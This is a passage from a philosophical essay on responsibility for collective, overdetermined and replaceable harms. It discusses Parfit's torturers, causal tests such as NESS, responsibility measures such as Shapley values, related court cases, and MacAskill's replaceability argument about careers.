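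The objection is convincing against pain that nobody feels, but less so against a change in felt pain that the victim fails to notice. To notice a change, the victim has to compare how he feels now with how he felt before, and he may do that badly. Kagan himself accepts that the victim could miss a real difference between neighbouring states. Caspar Hare suggested to him that we might call such differences imperceptible and still say that the victim feels worse, and Kagan agrees that this would be enough for his purposes. This brings his view close to Parfit's.

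Barnett argues against the claim that one drop of water more or less can never change how much a person suffers, and he does so without relying on the victim's reports or on a long chain of small steps. He uses a version of Parfit's water cart with ten thousand thirsty travellers, where each pint gives every traveller one extra drop. Suppose we have shared out 5,000 pints in the way that relieves the most suffering. If one drop never matters, we can take a drop from everyone who has water without making anybody worse off. No canteen holds more than a pint, so at least 5,000 people have some, and we collect at least half a pint. Giving this to one traveller who needs it reduces total suffering, which is impossible if the original distribution was the best. Barnett concedes that someone who thinks suffering is imprecise could deny that there is a best distribution.

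His other argument doesn't need one. One traveller stands on each step of a staircase with 10,000 steps, and the canteen on each step holds as many drops as the step's number. The woman at the bottom proposes that she go to the top while everyone else moves down one step. She would gain almost a pint, and each of the others would lose a drop. If one drop never matters, this would reduce the total suffering. But there would still be one traveller on each step, so if they are all equally sensitive to thirst, the total should stay the same.

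We can do the same with the torturers' machines. Suppose a thousand equally sensitive victims are at settings 1 to 1,000, one at each setting. We move the victim at 1,000 down to 1 and everyone else up a notch. If one notch never makes pain worse, we have rescued someone from agony without making anyone else's pain worse. But there is still one victim at every setting, and after a thousand such moves everyone is back where they started, even though each move was supposed to reduce the suffering.

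In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021) show the same contradiction with just three people. For simplicity, they assume that two drops affect a person's suffering but one doesn't.

| Water received | Arrangement A | Arrangement B | Arrangement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 drops | Alice | Carla | Bob |
| 2 drops | Bob | Alice | Carla |
| 1 drop | Carla | Bob | Alice |

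Moving from A to B gives Carla two more drops and takes one from each of the others, so B contains less suffering than A. For the same reason, C contains less than B, and A contains less than C. Anyone who accepts all three claims has to say that comparisons of suffering can run in a circle, from A through B and C back to A.

This is a better argument than Kagan's because it doesn't depend on the victim reporting anything. But it proves less than Parfit needs. Carlson and colleagues point out that the staircase shows only that at least one drop makes a difference. They also argue that if a hundred drops relieve someone's suffering, at least one of them must do so by itself. That still doesn't show that every drop helps. Gunnemyr goes further in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), holding that each act in these cases makes a morally relevant difference, since imperceptible harms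 are harms.

Even if every press does some harm, a thousand tiny harms may not be as bad as one great harm of the same total size. Barnett considers this idea for benefits, where giving one person a whole pint seems more valuable than giving ten thousand people a drop each. If it is, then moving the woman from the bottom of the staircase to the top is an improvement after all, even though it only changes who stands where. Barnett discusses a possible defence from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, on which a weak claim to help can stop counting when it competes with a much stronger one. But this would do little to defend the torturers, because their victims' thousand small claims compete only with the torturers' wish to press the button.

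### Harms that exist only in the aggregate

Carlson and colleagues consider one more way to keep the idea that a single drop makes no difference to anyone, which is that a group can suffer more although none of its members does. They compare this with a committee that becomes more confused when one member grows more confident in her own eccentric opinion, though nobody on it is more confused. On this view, when everyone else on the staircase moves down, the group's suffering increases enough to cancel the gain of the person who moves to the top. A torturer could then harm a group of a thousand people without harming any of its members.

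They reject the idea with another example. Suppose it takes at least 100 drops to affect anyone's suffering, and Dee and Ed have 500 drops each. Changing their amounts to 600 and 401 helps Dee and makes no difference to Ed, who loses only 99. Changing them again to 501 each helps Ed, who gains 100, and makes no difference to Dee, who loses only 99. Together, the two changes should therefore reduce the pair's suffering. But each person ends up with only one extra drop, and it would be very strange if that relieved them as a pair when it takes 100 drops to relieve either one.

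Elizabeth Kahn uses the idea of aggregate harm differently in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023). She considers bad outcomes of many acts that nobody intentionally coordinates. Such a harm is essentially aggregative if it is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms attributable to the individual acts. A harm can meet this definition without a group feeling anything. Essentially aggregative harm leaves a gap in responsibility, because we can foresee and prevent it but can't find anyone to hold responsible for all of it.

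Kahn treats the torturers as an "insignificant difference" case, in which small changes in the current don't affect the pain but large ones do. Her real-world examples include gentrification, microaggressions and systemic risk in finance. The torturers fit her definition only if they act independently, since she excludes people who share an intention to act together. Her real-world examples also probably have thresholds. One affluent newcomer may outbid the family that would otherwise have rented the flat, even if her arrival doesn't change the neighbourhood. Kahn acknowledges that it is controversial whether insignificant difference cases exist.

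Her practical proposals don't depend on settling that. She argues that people have a duty to work towards institutions that can prevent such harms. When serious harm is imminent, they also have a duty to refrain from the kind of act that contributes to it, if doing so could help prevent it.

### The thousandth press

Suppose 999 torturers have pressed their buttons and the last one hesitates. All thousand victims are in severe pain, and he can't undo that. According to Kagan, he should ask whether one more press might make any of them feel worse. He knows that he is the last, but not which presses the victims feel, so he should assume that some of them will feel his. If he somehow knew that no one ever feels a difference from the final press, he would be like the customer who knows that his chicken won't affect the butcher's order. Kagan would then have no objection based on that press's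 effects on the victims.

On Parfit's view, the last press makes every victim's pain slightly worse, whether or not they notice. If each turn adds the same amount, the torturer does as much harm as he did in the old days, and the 999 earlier presses do not excuse him. Barnett's argument shows that some steps matter, but not that this one does.

If Nefsky is right about vagueness, the last press may not make any victim feel worse, and the reason against it must be something else, such as the part it plays in bringing about the harm. Someone who cares only about whether the victims are in severe pain will find it even harder to condemn the man who makes that press. The boundary of "severe pain" may be vague, but the victims are already well past it, so his press doesn't push them across it wherever we draw the line. Kahn's duty of restraint also seems to lapse, because holding back can no longer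 prevent the outcome. She could still tell him to help set up an authority that would stop anyone from pressing the buttons tomorrow.

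## Harms that would have happened anyway: overdetermination

Two assassins, neither aware of the other, shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The harm is definite and perceptible, yet each assassin can say that he made no difference. The victim would have died at the same instant without his shot, so the marginal contribution of each shot is zero.

Courts usually identify causes with the but-for test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. If two gunmen shoot a man and either wound alone would have killed him, then on this test neither gunman caused his death, even though he would be alive if neither had fired.

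A harm is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs and would still occur if we took any one of them away. In pre-emption, one cause acts before another can. If one assassin kills a man while a second is still taking aim, the second has killed nobody, though he would have killed the man a moment later. The but-for test fails here too, because it implies that the first assassin did not cause the death.

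Bernstein (2010), in *Essays on Overdetermination*, complains that philosophers have not specified overdetermination precisely enough and so have conflated several questions about it. Two that are easy to conflate are whether a harm would have happened without an act and whether the act helped to produce it. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, separate them with a story about Robinson, who lives on an island in a lake. Fifty-one people, including Tom, shovel garden waste into the lake. The water rises and Robinson drowns. In one version, it takes all fifty-one loads to flood the island, so Robinson would have survived without Tom's. In another, the other fifty loads are more than enough, but Tom's may still be part of what raises the water. In a third, Tom shovels in his waste after Robinson has drowned.

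Barry and Øverland see no reason for the latecomer in the third version to hold back, unless his act is disrespectful or has some other bad effect. "It was happening anyway" is a good defence for him. Whether that defence works in the middle version, the one they count as overdetermination, is much less clear. They also stipulate that Tom knows his load will make no difference, so, like Kagan's customer after the phone call, he has no reason to stop based on expected harm.

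### Who belongs to the set?

Parfit says of the assassins what he said of the torturers, that each act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He proposed that the people who together do a harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have suffered it. In this case, that group is the two assassins. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. If a man was eating an ice cream across the street, the victim would have lived if he and the assassins had all acted differently, but the victim would also have lived if only the assassins had.

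A superfluous third gunman can cause more trouble for the proposal. If any one of the three bullets would have killed the victim by itself, the proposal still works, because all three gunmen must be in the group. But suppose it takes two bullets to kill the victim, and all three men hit him at once. He would have lived if any two of them had held their fire, so there are three smallest groups of two, and each gunman can point to the one that leaves him out. The problem is worse in Robinson's case. If forty loads are enough to flood the island, he would have lived if any twelve of the fifty-one people had kept their waste at home, and there are nearly 159 billion ways to choose those twelve.

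Petersson (2018) raises a more basic objection in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, arguing that the pair of assassins doesn't make the victim worse off either. If one man holds his fire, the pair of shots doesn't occur, but the victim still dies. Parfit instead compares what happened with a world in which neither man fires. A defender might ask why that comparison is a mistake, since when we ask what the hundred bandits did to the village, we compare the raid with no raid, not with a raid by ninety-nine. Petersson gives up the idea of harm by a plurality, but thinks this changes less than one might expect about who acts wrongly and who is responsible.

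His earlier paper, *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), suggested another way to understand Parfit's examples. Each act belongs to the set because it is causally related to the death, even though it makes no marginal contribution, and a consequentialist could accept that this makes the act wrong. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's view altogether and looks to the agents' intentions. That is plausible for assassins, who mean to kill, but it helps less with Tom, who only wants to get rid of his waste. In his case, we need to know whether someone can be a cause of a death that would have happened anyway.

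### Causes that were not necessary

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test in 1985 that allows this. Under his NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", a condition is a cause of a result if it was needed to make some set of actual conditions sufficient for that result. For the first assassin, one such set contains his shot, the victim's position and the absence of a bulletproof vest, but not the other assassin's shot. That set was sufficient for the death, but would not have been without his shot, so he is a cause. By the same reasoning, the other assassin is too. Where it takes two bullets to kill, each of the three gunmen belongs to a sufficient pair. Tom is a cause because his load is a necessary element of a sufficient set containing it and thirty-nine others.

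Barry and Øverland think the NESS test counts too many people as contributing to a harm. In a case they discuss, Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a shop window. Bill's rock breaks it, and Ben's flies through the hole a moment later without touching the glass. Barry and Øverland say Ben's throw passes the test, since a well-aimed rock is sufficient to break a window, yet Ben plainly did not help to break it. One could reply that a rock breaks a window only by hitting the glass, and Ben's never did, so the *actual* conditions on his side were not sufficient. But then the result of the test depends heavily on how finely we describe the conditions.

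The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by modeling the events. On their account, an act can be a cause even if the result doesn't actually depend on it, as long as it would under some contingency. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, explains this with a similar pair, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw is a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if she threw.

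A further condition rules out Billy's throw as a cause, even though it seems to qualify when we imagine that Suzy had not thrown. Under that contingency, the result must still occur when we restore the intermediate events to what they actually were. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, but his rock still doesn't hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole, so his throw fails the test.

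This works only if the model includes a variable for whether each rock hits. In a simpler model with only the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy and Billy have the same role, so both are causes. Anyone using the account therefore still has to find out what happened. The account does explain why the two assassins differ from Suzy and Billy, since both bullets hit.

### Two measures of responsibility

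Chockler and Halpern extended this account to give each cause a degree of responsibility. Let k be the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the result depended on the act. The degree is then

1/(k + 1)

If the act was already decisive, k is 0 and the degree is 1. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. To make the first assassin's shot decisive, we have to change one thing, the other man's shot, so his degree is 1/2. In a vote that a candidate wins by 11 to 0, five of the other voters have to switch sides before the result is 6 to 5 and a single vote can swing it, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

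The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Economists designed it to divide a surplus fairly among the people who produced it. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes it as an average of marginal contributions. The participants join one at a time, and each participant's value is the amount he adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. The first assassin adds the whole death if he arrives before the second and nothing if he arrives after, so his average is 1/2, the same as his degree of responsibility. In the 11 to 0 vote, a voter adds the victory only when he arrives sixth, which happens in one-eleventh of the orders, so his Shapley value is 1/11.

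Here are both measures for these and some related cases.

| Case | Changes required (k) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two assassins, either bullet enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two assassins, both bullets necessary | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Vote won 11–0, each winning voter | 5 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Vote won 6–5, each winning voter | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Ten people act, harm begins at six | 4 | 1/5 | 1/10 |

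The Shapley values in each case add up to 1 by assumption. *MACIE* (2025) calls this assumption efficiency and lists it with symmetry, the assumption that identical participants get identical amounts. These two assumptions are enough to give 1/2 and 1/11 without going through the orders. The degrees of responsibility need not add up to any fixed total. They add up to 11/6 in the 11 to 0 vote and to 6 in the 6 to 5 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree doesn't behave like a probability, although it is a number between 0 and 1.

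Chockler and Halpern noticed a drawback of their measure. It assigns a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1 to 0 election and to each winning voter in a 100 to 99 election, yet one of those hundred might fairly say, "Don't just blame me". The Shapley value gives 1 to the lone voter and 1/100 to each of the hundred.

The two measures also differ when people contribute unequal amounts. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, describe three firms that pour chemicals into a pond where more than 75 units will kill the salmon. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each. In another of their examples, three people put weights on a railway bridge that will collapse under the next train if they add six units or more. One weight is six units and the other two are three each. Working out both measures for these cases gives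 the following results.

| Participant | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond: the firm with 50 units | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pond: each firm with 30 units | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Bridge: the six-unit weight | No | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bridge: each three-unit weight | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The six-unit weight could have brought the bridch down alone, but a three-unit weight could not. The degree of responsibility doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the fewest changes needed to make a weight decisive, which is one for every weight. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the same criticism of the degree using a similar example. It adds that the degree allows comparisons between cases, while a Shapley value compares a participant only with others in the same case. Neither measure always reflects the size of a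 contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, and another dumps 100. Both measures treat the two people equally because both loads were needed to bring the porch down, though the first person may seem more to blame.

When the participants are interchangeable, each one's Shapley value is an equal share of the total, so it would mislead Parfit's fifth rescuer just as the share-of-the-total view would.

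### Is it wrong to overdetermine a harm?

None of this settles whether Tom should keep his waste at home. A sceptic can grant that he would be a cause of Robinson's death and ask why that matters if Robinson is no worse off. Barry and Øverland take this view seriously. The sceptic can also say that people are still inclined to condemn Tom because they associate dumping waste with flooding and find it hard to believe that anyone could be sure his load would make no difference.

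One popular reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but the answer depends on how we describe what Tom does. Robinson would drown if everyone shovelled waste into the lake, but not if everyone did so only when it made no difference. Insisting on the first description also has odd results, because it stops people from taking account of how others will actually behave. Barry and Øverland borrow Glover's example, in which I might not want everyone to carry weapons but still be entitled to carry them when I know that everyone around me does.

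A better argument against the sceptic concerns self-defence. Suppose that Robinson could protect himself, but only by imposing a significant burden on each of the people shovelling waste. Barry and Øverland think he may impose a much greater burden on them than on an innocent bystander. If Tom had no reason to refrain from shovelling, this difference would be hard to explain.

They propose that the reason against Tom's act depends on how bad the outcome is and on the probability that he will be one of the people who actually bring it about. If forty loads flood the island and exactly forty people act, he is certain to be among them. With forty-one people the probability is 40/41, and with fifty-one it is 40/51, or about 78 per cent. If one load were enough and fifty-one people acted, it would be 1/51. This resembles Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame", a person's expected degree of responsibility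 given what he knew before he acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks he is as likely as anyone to have it, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

The proposal gives strange results in large crowds. With 400 people at the lake, the probability that Tom's load helps drown Robinson is 10 per cent, and with 4,000 it is 1 per cent. So the reason against joining in nearly disappears as the crowd grows, even though Robinson is just as certain to drown. The share-of-the-total view has the same defect, because a participant can shrink his share by recruiting others.

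Timing also matters in a way that seems arbitrary. Those figures assume that people act one after another, so that the first forty flood the island and the rest add nothing. Barry and Øverland say that if all fifty-one tip in their waste at the same moment, each person contributes, with 40/51 of each person's waste helping to cause the flood. Tom's probability of being a contributor is then 1, however many people join him. It is hard to believe that he has a much stronger reason to stay at home merely because everyone will act at once.

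They don't claim that overdetermining a death is as bad as causing one that would not otherwise have happened. Someone who fires a revolver with 51 chambers and one bullet at a person's head has a 1/51 chance of being the killer, and so does each of 51 people who shoot at him when a single bullet will kill. But only the person with the revolver might make a difference to whether the victim lives. So Tom may tip his waste into the lake if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, though this would be impermissible if Robinson would otherwise have lived. But they think he shouldn't do it merely to help Alice tidy her garden, even if fifteen loads would flood the island and he is therefore unlikely to be among those who drown Robinson.

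They also ask what Tom should do if disposing of the waste lets him extract precious stones from his land. They think he should share the proceeds with Robinson's relatives. If he turns out to have helped raise the water over the island, he has no claim to the proceeds and also owes compensation.

This intermediate view fits most people's judgements better than either extreme. Its justification is less secure, because the probability of being a cause matters only if being a cause matters apart from any difference one makes. The sceptic denies that it does, and Barry and Øverland acknowledge that they haven't disproved him.

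### Does having company reduce the blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thought that if both assassins did wrong, neither is less to blame than a man who had killed the victim alone. In a 1985 paper he denied that responsibility for an outcome is a fixed amount to be divided among the guilty, like a pie. On his view, a person's responsibility depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. The second assassin's bullet doesn't change what the first man did, intended or foresaw.

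This seems right when either bullet would have been enough, but more doubtful when it took both. Zimmerman held that each assassin is still fully responsible, because every shot depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire, and it shouldn't matter that one of those conditions was another gunman's shot. A critic can accept his point about the pie but reply that in the ordinary case one shot causes the death, whereas a shot that kills only together with another merely contributes to it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the other shot came from a guilty person or from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off.

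Chockler and Halpern's measure ranks the cases the other way round. It gives each assassin 1/2 if either bullet was enough and 1 if both were necessary. Both rankings make sense if the first measures how much each shot contributed to the death and Chockler and Halpern's measures how close each shooter came to deciding alone whether the victim died. But their degree of responsibility falls merely because somebody else also fired, which is what Zimmerman objected to. The Shapley value more clearly treats responsibility as a pie to be divided, since its values have to add up to 1.

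The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has argued that someone can be responsible for an outcome that his conduct didn't cause. In her example, a chemical leak will blow up a plant unless two employees in different rooms each press a button at the same moment. Each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, given what the other did. Sartorio concludes that neither omission caused the explosion, but that both employees are responsible for it. Someone who thinks each omission was a cause can still hold that people are responsible only for what they cause. Either way, it would be a poor result if each employee were excused because the other also failed to press his button.

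Ordinary judgements about blame are more sensitive to other people's behaviour than Zimmerman's view allows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) ran three experiments on blame within groups and found that it depends on the relations between the members. Suppose a team wins if Carol and at least one of Ann and Ben solve their puzzles. Ann fails and the team loses. If Carol succeeded, the team would have won had Ann succeeded too. If Ben succeeded and Carol failed, Ann's success would have changed nothing. People blame a player like Ann more in the first case. In 2013 the same three researchers proposed that people consider both how critical someone's contribution seemed beforehand and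 how close it came to being decisive.

Other experiments suggest that people divide responsibility for harm in particular. LMU Munich's *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions* describes a study in which people punished members of a group less than lone offenders for a murder, but punished both equally for a failed attempt. When the researchers also asked about a group assault that caused injury and a crass violation of moral norms that had no victim, respondents divided responsibility only for the assault. If participants had been lenient because they thought people in groups have less wicked intentions, they should have been more lenient toward group members for the failed attempt too.

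These experiments can't show whether people are right to divide blame in this way. They may be thinking about compensation, which is a fixed amount because the victim's family should not receive the full value of their loss from each assassin. Once two assassins have paid for the whole loss, the third has nothing left to pay, even if all three were equally to blame.

### How courts decide

There is a similar case to the two assassins in law. Two campers each fail to put out a campfire, the fires merge, and the combined fire burns down a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Ferey and Dehez quote the American Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, which treats each camper's negligence as a cause. It does the same when three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain and send it over the edge, though any two of them would have been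 enough. So a person can be liable for damage that his own act was neither necessary nor sufficient to produce.

Barry and Øverland note that the law sometimes excuses a person whose act was sufficient to cause the harm if the other sufficient cause was a natural event, such as a fire started by lightning. It is hard to see why the camper's negligence should matter less because lightning, rather than a person, started the other fire. Perhaps the thought is that compensation would leave the lodge's owner better off than if the camper had been careful, since he would then have lost the lodge anyway and had no one to sue.

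Cases of toxic exposure are harder, because nobody may know which dose did the damage. When a disease requires a threshold dose, the Restatement treats each exposure before the victim contracted the disease as a cause, even if the total was well above the threshold. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers negligently exposed them to it. They could not show that they would have escaped the disease if any particular employer had not been negligent. The House of Lords nevertheless allowed them to recover from an employer who had materially increased the risk.

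In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords decided how much each employer should pay, limiting its liability to a share that reflected its contribution to the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can again recover the whole sum from one employer, who may then seek contributions from the others. The difference matters most when some of the employers are bankrupt, because the victim loses their shares under the *Barker* rule, whereas the solvent employers must cover them under the rule Parliament restored. American law often makes solvent defendants cover the missing shares too. In Chockler and Halpern's example, if Suzy and Billy break a bottle worth $100 together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

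Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case in which the amount owed depends on whether we calculate it before or after the harm occurs. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him an expected $30. If Glenn catches a cold, there is a 1 in 3 chance that he would have escaped it without the spraying, which suggests damages of $100. The two figures are consistent, because Joe would pay $100 in 30 per cent of cases, or $30 on average. A court that required proof that the spraying probably caused the cold would award Glenn nothing, and Joe could keep spraying without paying for the illness it causes.

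Criminal courts have more reason to insist on the but-for test, because a mistake can add decades to someone's sentence. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had sold heroin to a long-term drug user. The buyer died after a binge on several drugs. Experts said the heroin had contributed to his death but could not say that he would have lived without it. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the use of the drug, and the Court held that this normally requires but-for causation, so the heroin's contribution was not enough.

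Under the ruling, someone who adds to a harm already under way can still be liable. The Court said that an act can be a but-for cause even when it only adds to other causes, as when somebody poisons a man who is already weakened by disease but would have lived without the poison. The ruling also doesn't clear the two assassins, because the Court limited its holding to cases where the drug was not enough to kill by itself.

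At the other extreme, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE over its very small contribution to climate change. He lives below a glacial lake that he feared would flood his home as the climate warmed. He said RWE was responsible for 0.47 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions and asked it to pay about €17,000, the same percentage of the cost of protecting his town. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim because the risk of a flood reaching his house in the next thirty years, about 1 per cent, was too low. But the judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for such protection in proportion to its share of emissions.

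That is a share of the total, and it doesn't require proof that the lake would be safe if RWE had never burned any coal. It is a sensible way to divide the cost of a wall among the companies whose emissions made it necessary. To find out how much harm another year of burning coal would do, RWE would have to estimate the damage from the extra tonnes instead of using the 0.47 per cent figure.

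## If I do not do it, someone else will: replaceability

In a variant of the two assassins case, only one of them fires, while the other waits nearby and will shoot if the first loses his nerve. The first man can still say that the victim would have died whatever he did. This defence relies on replaceability, the fact that someone else would do the act if this agent did not. Unlike in overdetermination, the second cause never operates, so the defence depends on a prediction about what the second man would have done.

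### George's job offer

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism. George, a chemist who deeply opposes chemical weapons, has the chance of a job developing them. If he turns it down, the job will go to a rival who will do the work with far greater zeal.

A utilitarian can reduce George's decision to one line. Let H₁ be the harm George would do in the job, H₂ the harm his rival would do in it, and p the probability that the rival takes it if George refuses. The net effect of accepting is then

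H₁ − p × H₂

This is George's expected marginal contribution to the harm, given that someone else may take the job if he declines. If it is negative, accepting the job reduces the expected harm. Suppose George would do 50 units of harm. Here is the net effect of his accepting for two possible rivals, one keener than George and one just like him.

| Rival | Certain to take the job | 70% likely to take it |
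|---|---|---|
| Would do 60 units of harm | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 − 42 = 8 |
| Would do 50 units of harm | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 − 35 = 15 |

If the keener rival is certain to take the job when George declines, George prevents ten units of harm by accepting it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the post would stay empty, accepting adds eight units of expected harm. Accepting reduces expected harm only if the chance of replacement is above 50/60, or about 83 per cent. If the rival is no keener than George, accepting adds to the expected harm unless replacement is certain. So "someone else would probably do it" is only a partial excuse, unless the other person would do more harm.

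Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse even when accepting would have better consequences. Comparing consequences leaves out George's integrity, by which Williams meant George's acting on the commitments that matter most to him. Utilitarianism requires George to drop his opposition to chemical weapons as soon as another person's plans make that the better option. Williams argued that this cuts George off from his convictions and lets other people's projects determine what he does.

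The people whom the rival's extra weapons would kill might complain that George is putting his own integrity above their lives. But Williams didn't think that integrity should always take priority. In a companion case, Jim can save nineteen people by killing one man who would die anyway, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right to say he should. According to MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, Williams objected that utilitarianism makes the answer in that case too obvious and can't explain why Jim ought to feel torn. One can consistently agree with the utilitarian about Jim but not about George, because the people whose lives are at stake are in front of Jim, and the benefit of George's accepting the job is far less certain.

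### Replaceable doctors and replaceable oil engineers

William MacAskill applies the same reasoning to ordinary careers. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declines, somebody slightly less effective will take the post and save perhaps nine. By taking it, she therefore saves only one extra life a week. (If there were a 30 per cent chance that the charity would find nobody else, she would save 10 − 0.7 × 9, or 3.7, extra lives.) If she instead takes a lucrative job and gives most of her pay to charity, nearly all the good her donations do is extra, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have given away very little.

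MacAskill then extends the argument to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. Someone else would do the job if she didn't, so her taking it probably doesn't increase the company's carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. He adds that if the world's poorest people understood this, they would all ask her to take the job.

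This is hard to reconcile with what he says about the doctor. Sophie saves more lives than her replacement because a good charity hires the best applicant. An oil company also tries to hire the best applicant, so if it prefers Sophie, it presumably expects her to be better than the runner-up at producing oil. MacAskill suggests she could deliberately cause less harm than her replacement, as Oskar Schindler did. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money he made to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. But few employers tolerate deliberate inefficiency for long, and an engineer who does her job badly may not earn enough to give much away.

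The argument that nobody is worse off also works only if the same people are harmed whoever has the job. That is plausible for carbon dioxide, which MacAskill says harms everyone slightly. But a trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from her replacement, and so harm different people. MacAskill thinks the job can still be the better choice, as long as she doesn't intend the harm. He compares a trader who does less damage than her replacement to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much damage or more, her donations must do far more good than her trading does harm. He accepts that it seems wrong to bomb a factory when that will kill 100 civilians and save 101.

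MacAskill grants that integrity may give George a reason to refuse, but denies that this applies to most people. He thinks many graduates have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and others have one that is based on a mistake. A climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company may be overlooking the good her salary could do for the climate. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research. But this reasoning seems to apply to George as well. If George opposes the job because he wants fewer chemical weapons, and there will be fewer if he takes it, then by the same reasoning his commitment is mistaken too. Anyone who still thinks George may refuse must hold that he can object to making such weapons himself, regardless of how many exist.

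MacAskill does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He says that a morally sensitive person could hardly do such work and that it would discredit the idea of earning to give. He also thinks there are much stronger reasons against it that have nothing to do with consequences. His objection must rest mainly on those reasons, since a camp guard may be just as replaceable as an oil engineer.

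A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre criticises the argument as it applies to finance. It quotes Allen, who claims to have worked on Wall Street for more than three decades, as saying that the participants in mortgage securitization could not undo the harm they caused even by giving away everything they ever made. That claim is about the whole industry, so MacAskill can accept it and still say that any one trader's replacement would have done the same damage. The post also observes that a trader can feel wholly responsible for the good her donations do but less burdened by the harm, because responsibility for it is shared. On MacAskill's view this asymmetry is partly justified, because her replacement would have made trades but not donations. It is less justified if the bank might not have replaced her.

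The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later decided that it had overstated the point. According to its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), someone who is a good personal fit for a job is probably not especially replaceable. The charity says that arguing that a person will have little impact because she is replaceable requires a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors. It also suggests that a job applicant ask the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire her.

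### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that the rival would do no harm if George took the job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that replacement happens in a chain, because whoever fills one post leaves or forgoes another, which somebody else may then fill. This can reverse the result for George. Suppose the rival is certain to take the job if George refuses, but would otherwise work in a second weapons laboratory, where he would do 45 units of harm and nobody would replace him. If George accepts, the two men together do 95 units. If he refuses, the rival takes the job and the total is 60. Accepting therefore adds 35 units of harm, whereas under the simple formula it prevented ten.

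The formula also ignores delay. If George's work and his rival's would each be spread evenly over ten years, and the laboratory would need a year to find the rival, the delay would reduce the rival's harm from 60 units to 54. By accepting, George would then prevent only four units of harm instead of ten, even though the laboratory was certain to find the rival eventually.

Refusing a job also affects wages. MacAskill notes that morally controversial jobs can pay more because fewer people want them. People who refuse such jobs therefore already cost employers money. One more refusal raises the wage very slightly, and employers tend to hire less when they have to pay more. The higher wage also attracts other workers, but this cancels only part of the effect, just as other people buying more beef when its price falls only partly offsets one person giving it up.

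George's refusal may also lower p for the next vacancy if other chemists, including the rival, hear of it. His acceptance may reassure someone who was about to refuse.

Accepting the job can also make it harder for George to refuse later. Once he works in the laboratory, his employer can use the same argument about each new task, since another chemist would run the experiment if he didn't. By then he may also depend on the salary and share his colleagues' views. MacAskill takes this risk of corruption seriously and suggests that people who earn to give should announce their plans publicly or even bind themselves legally to donate. George could make a similar promise never to work on certain projects. But if he declines the job, he loses the chance to object from inside to a project that outsiders will never hear about.

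### When everyone relies on it

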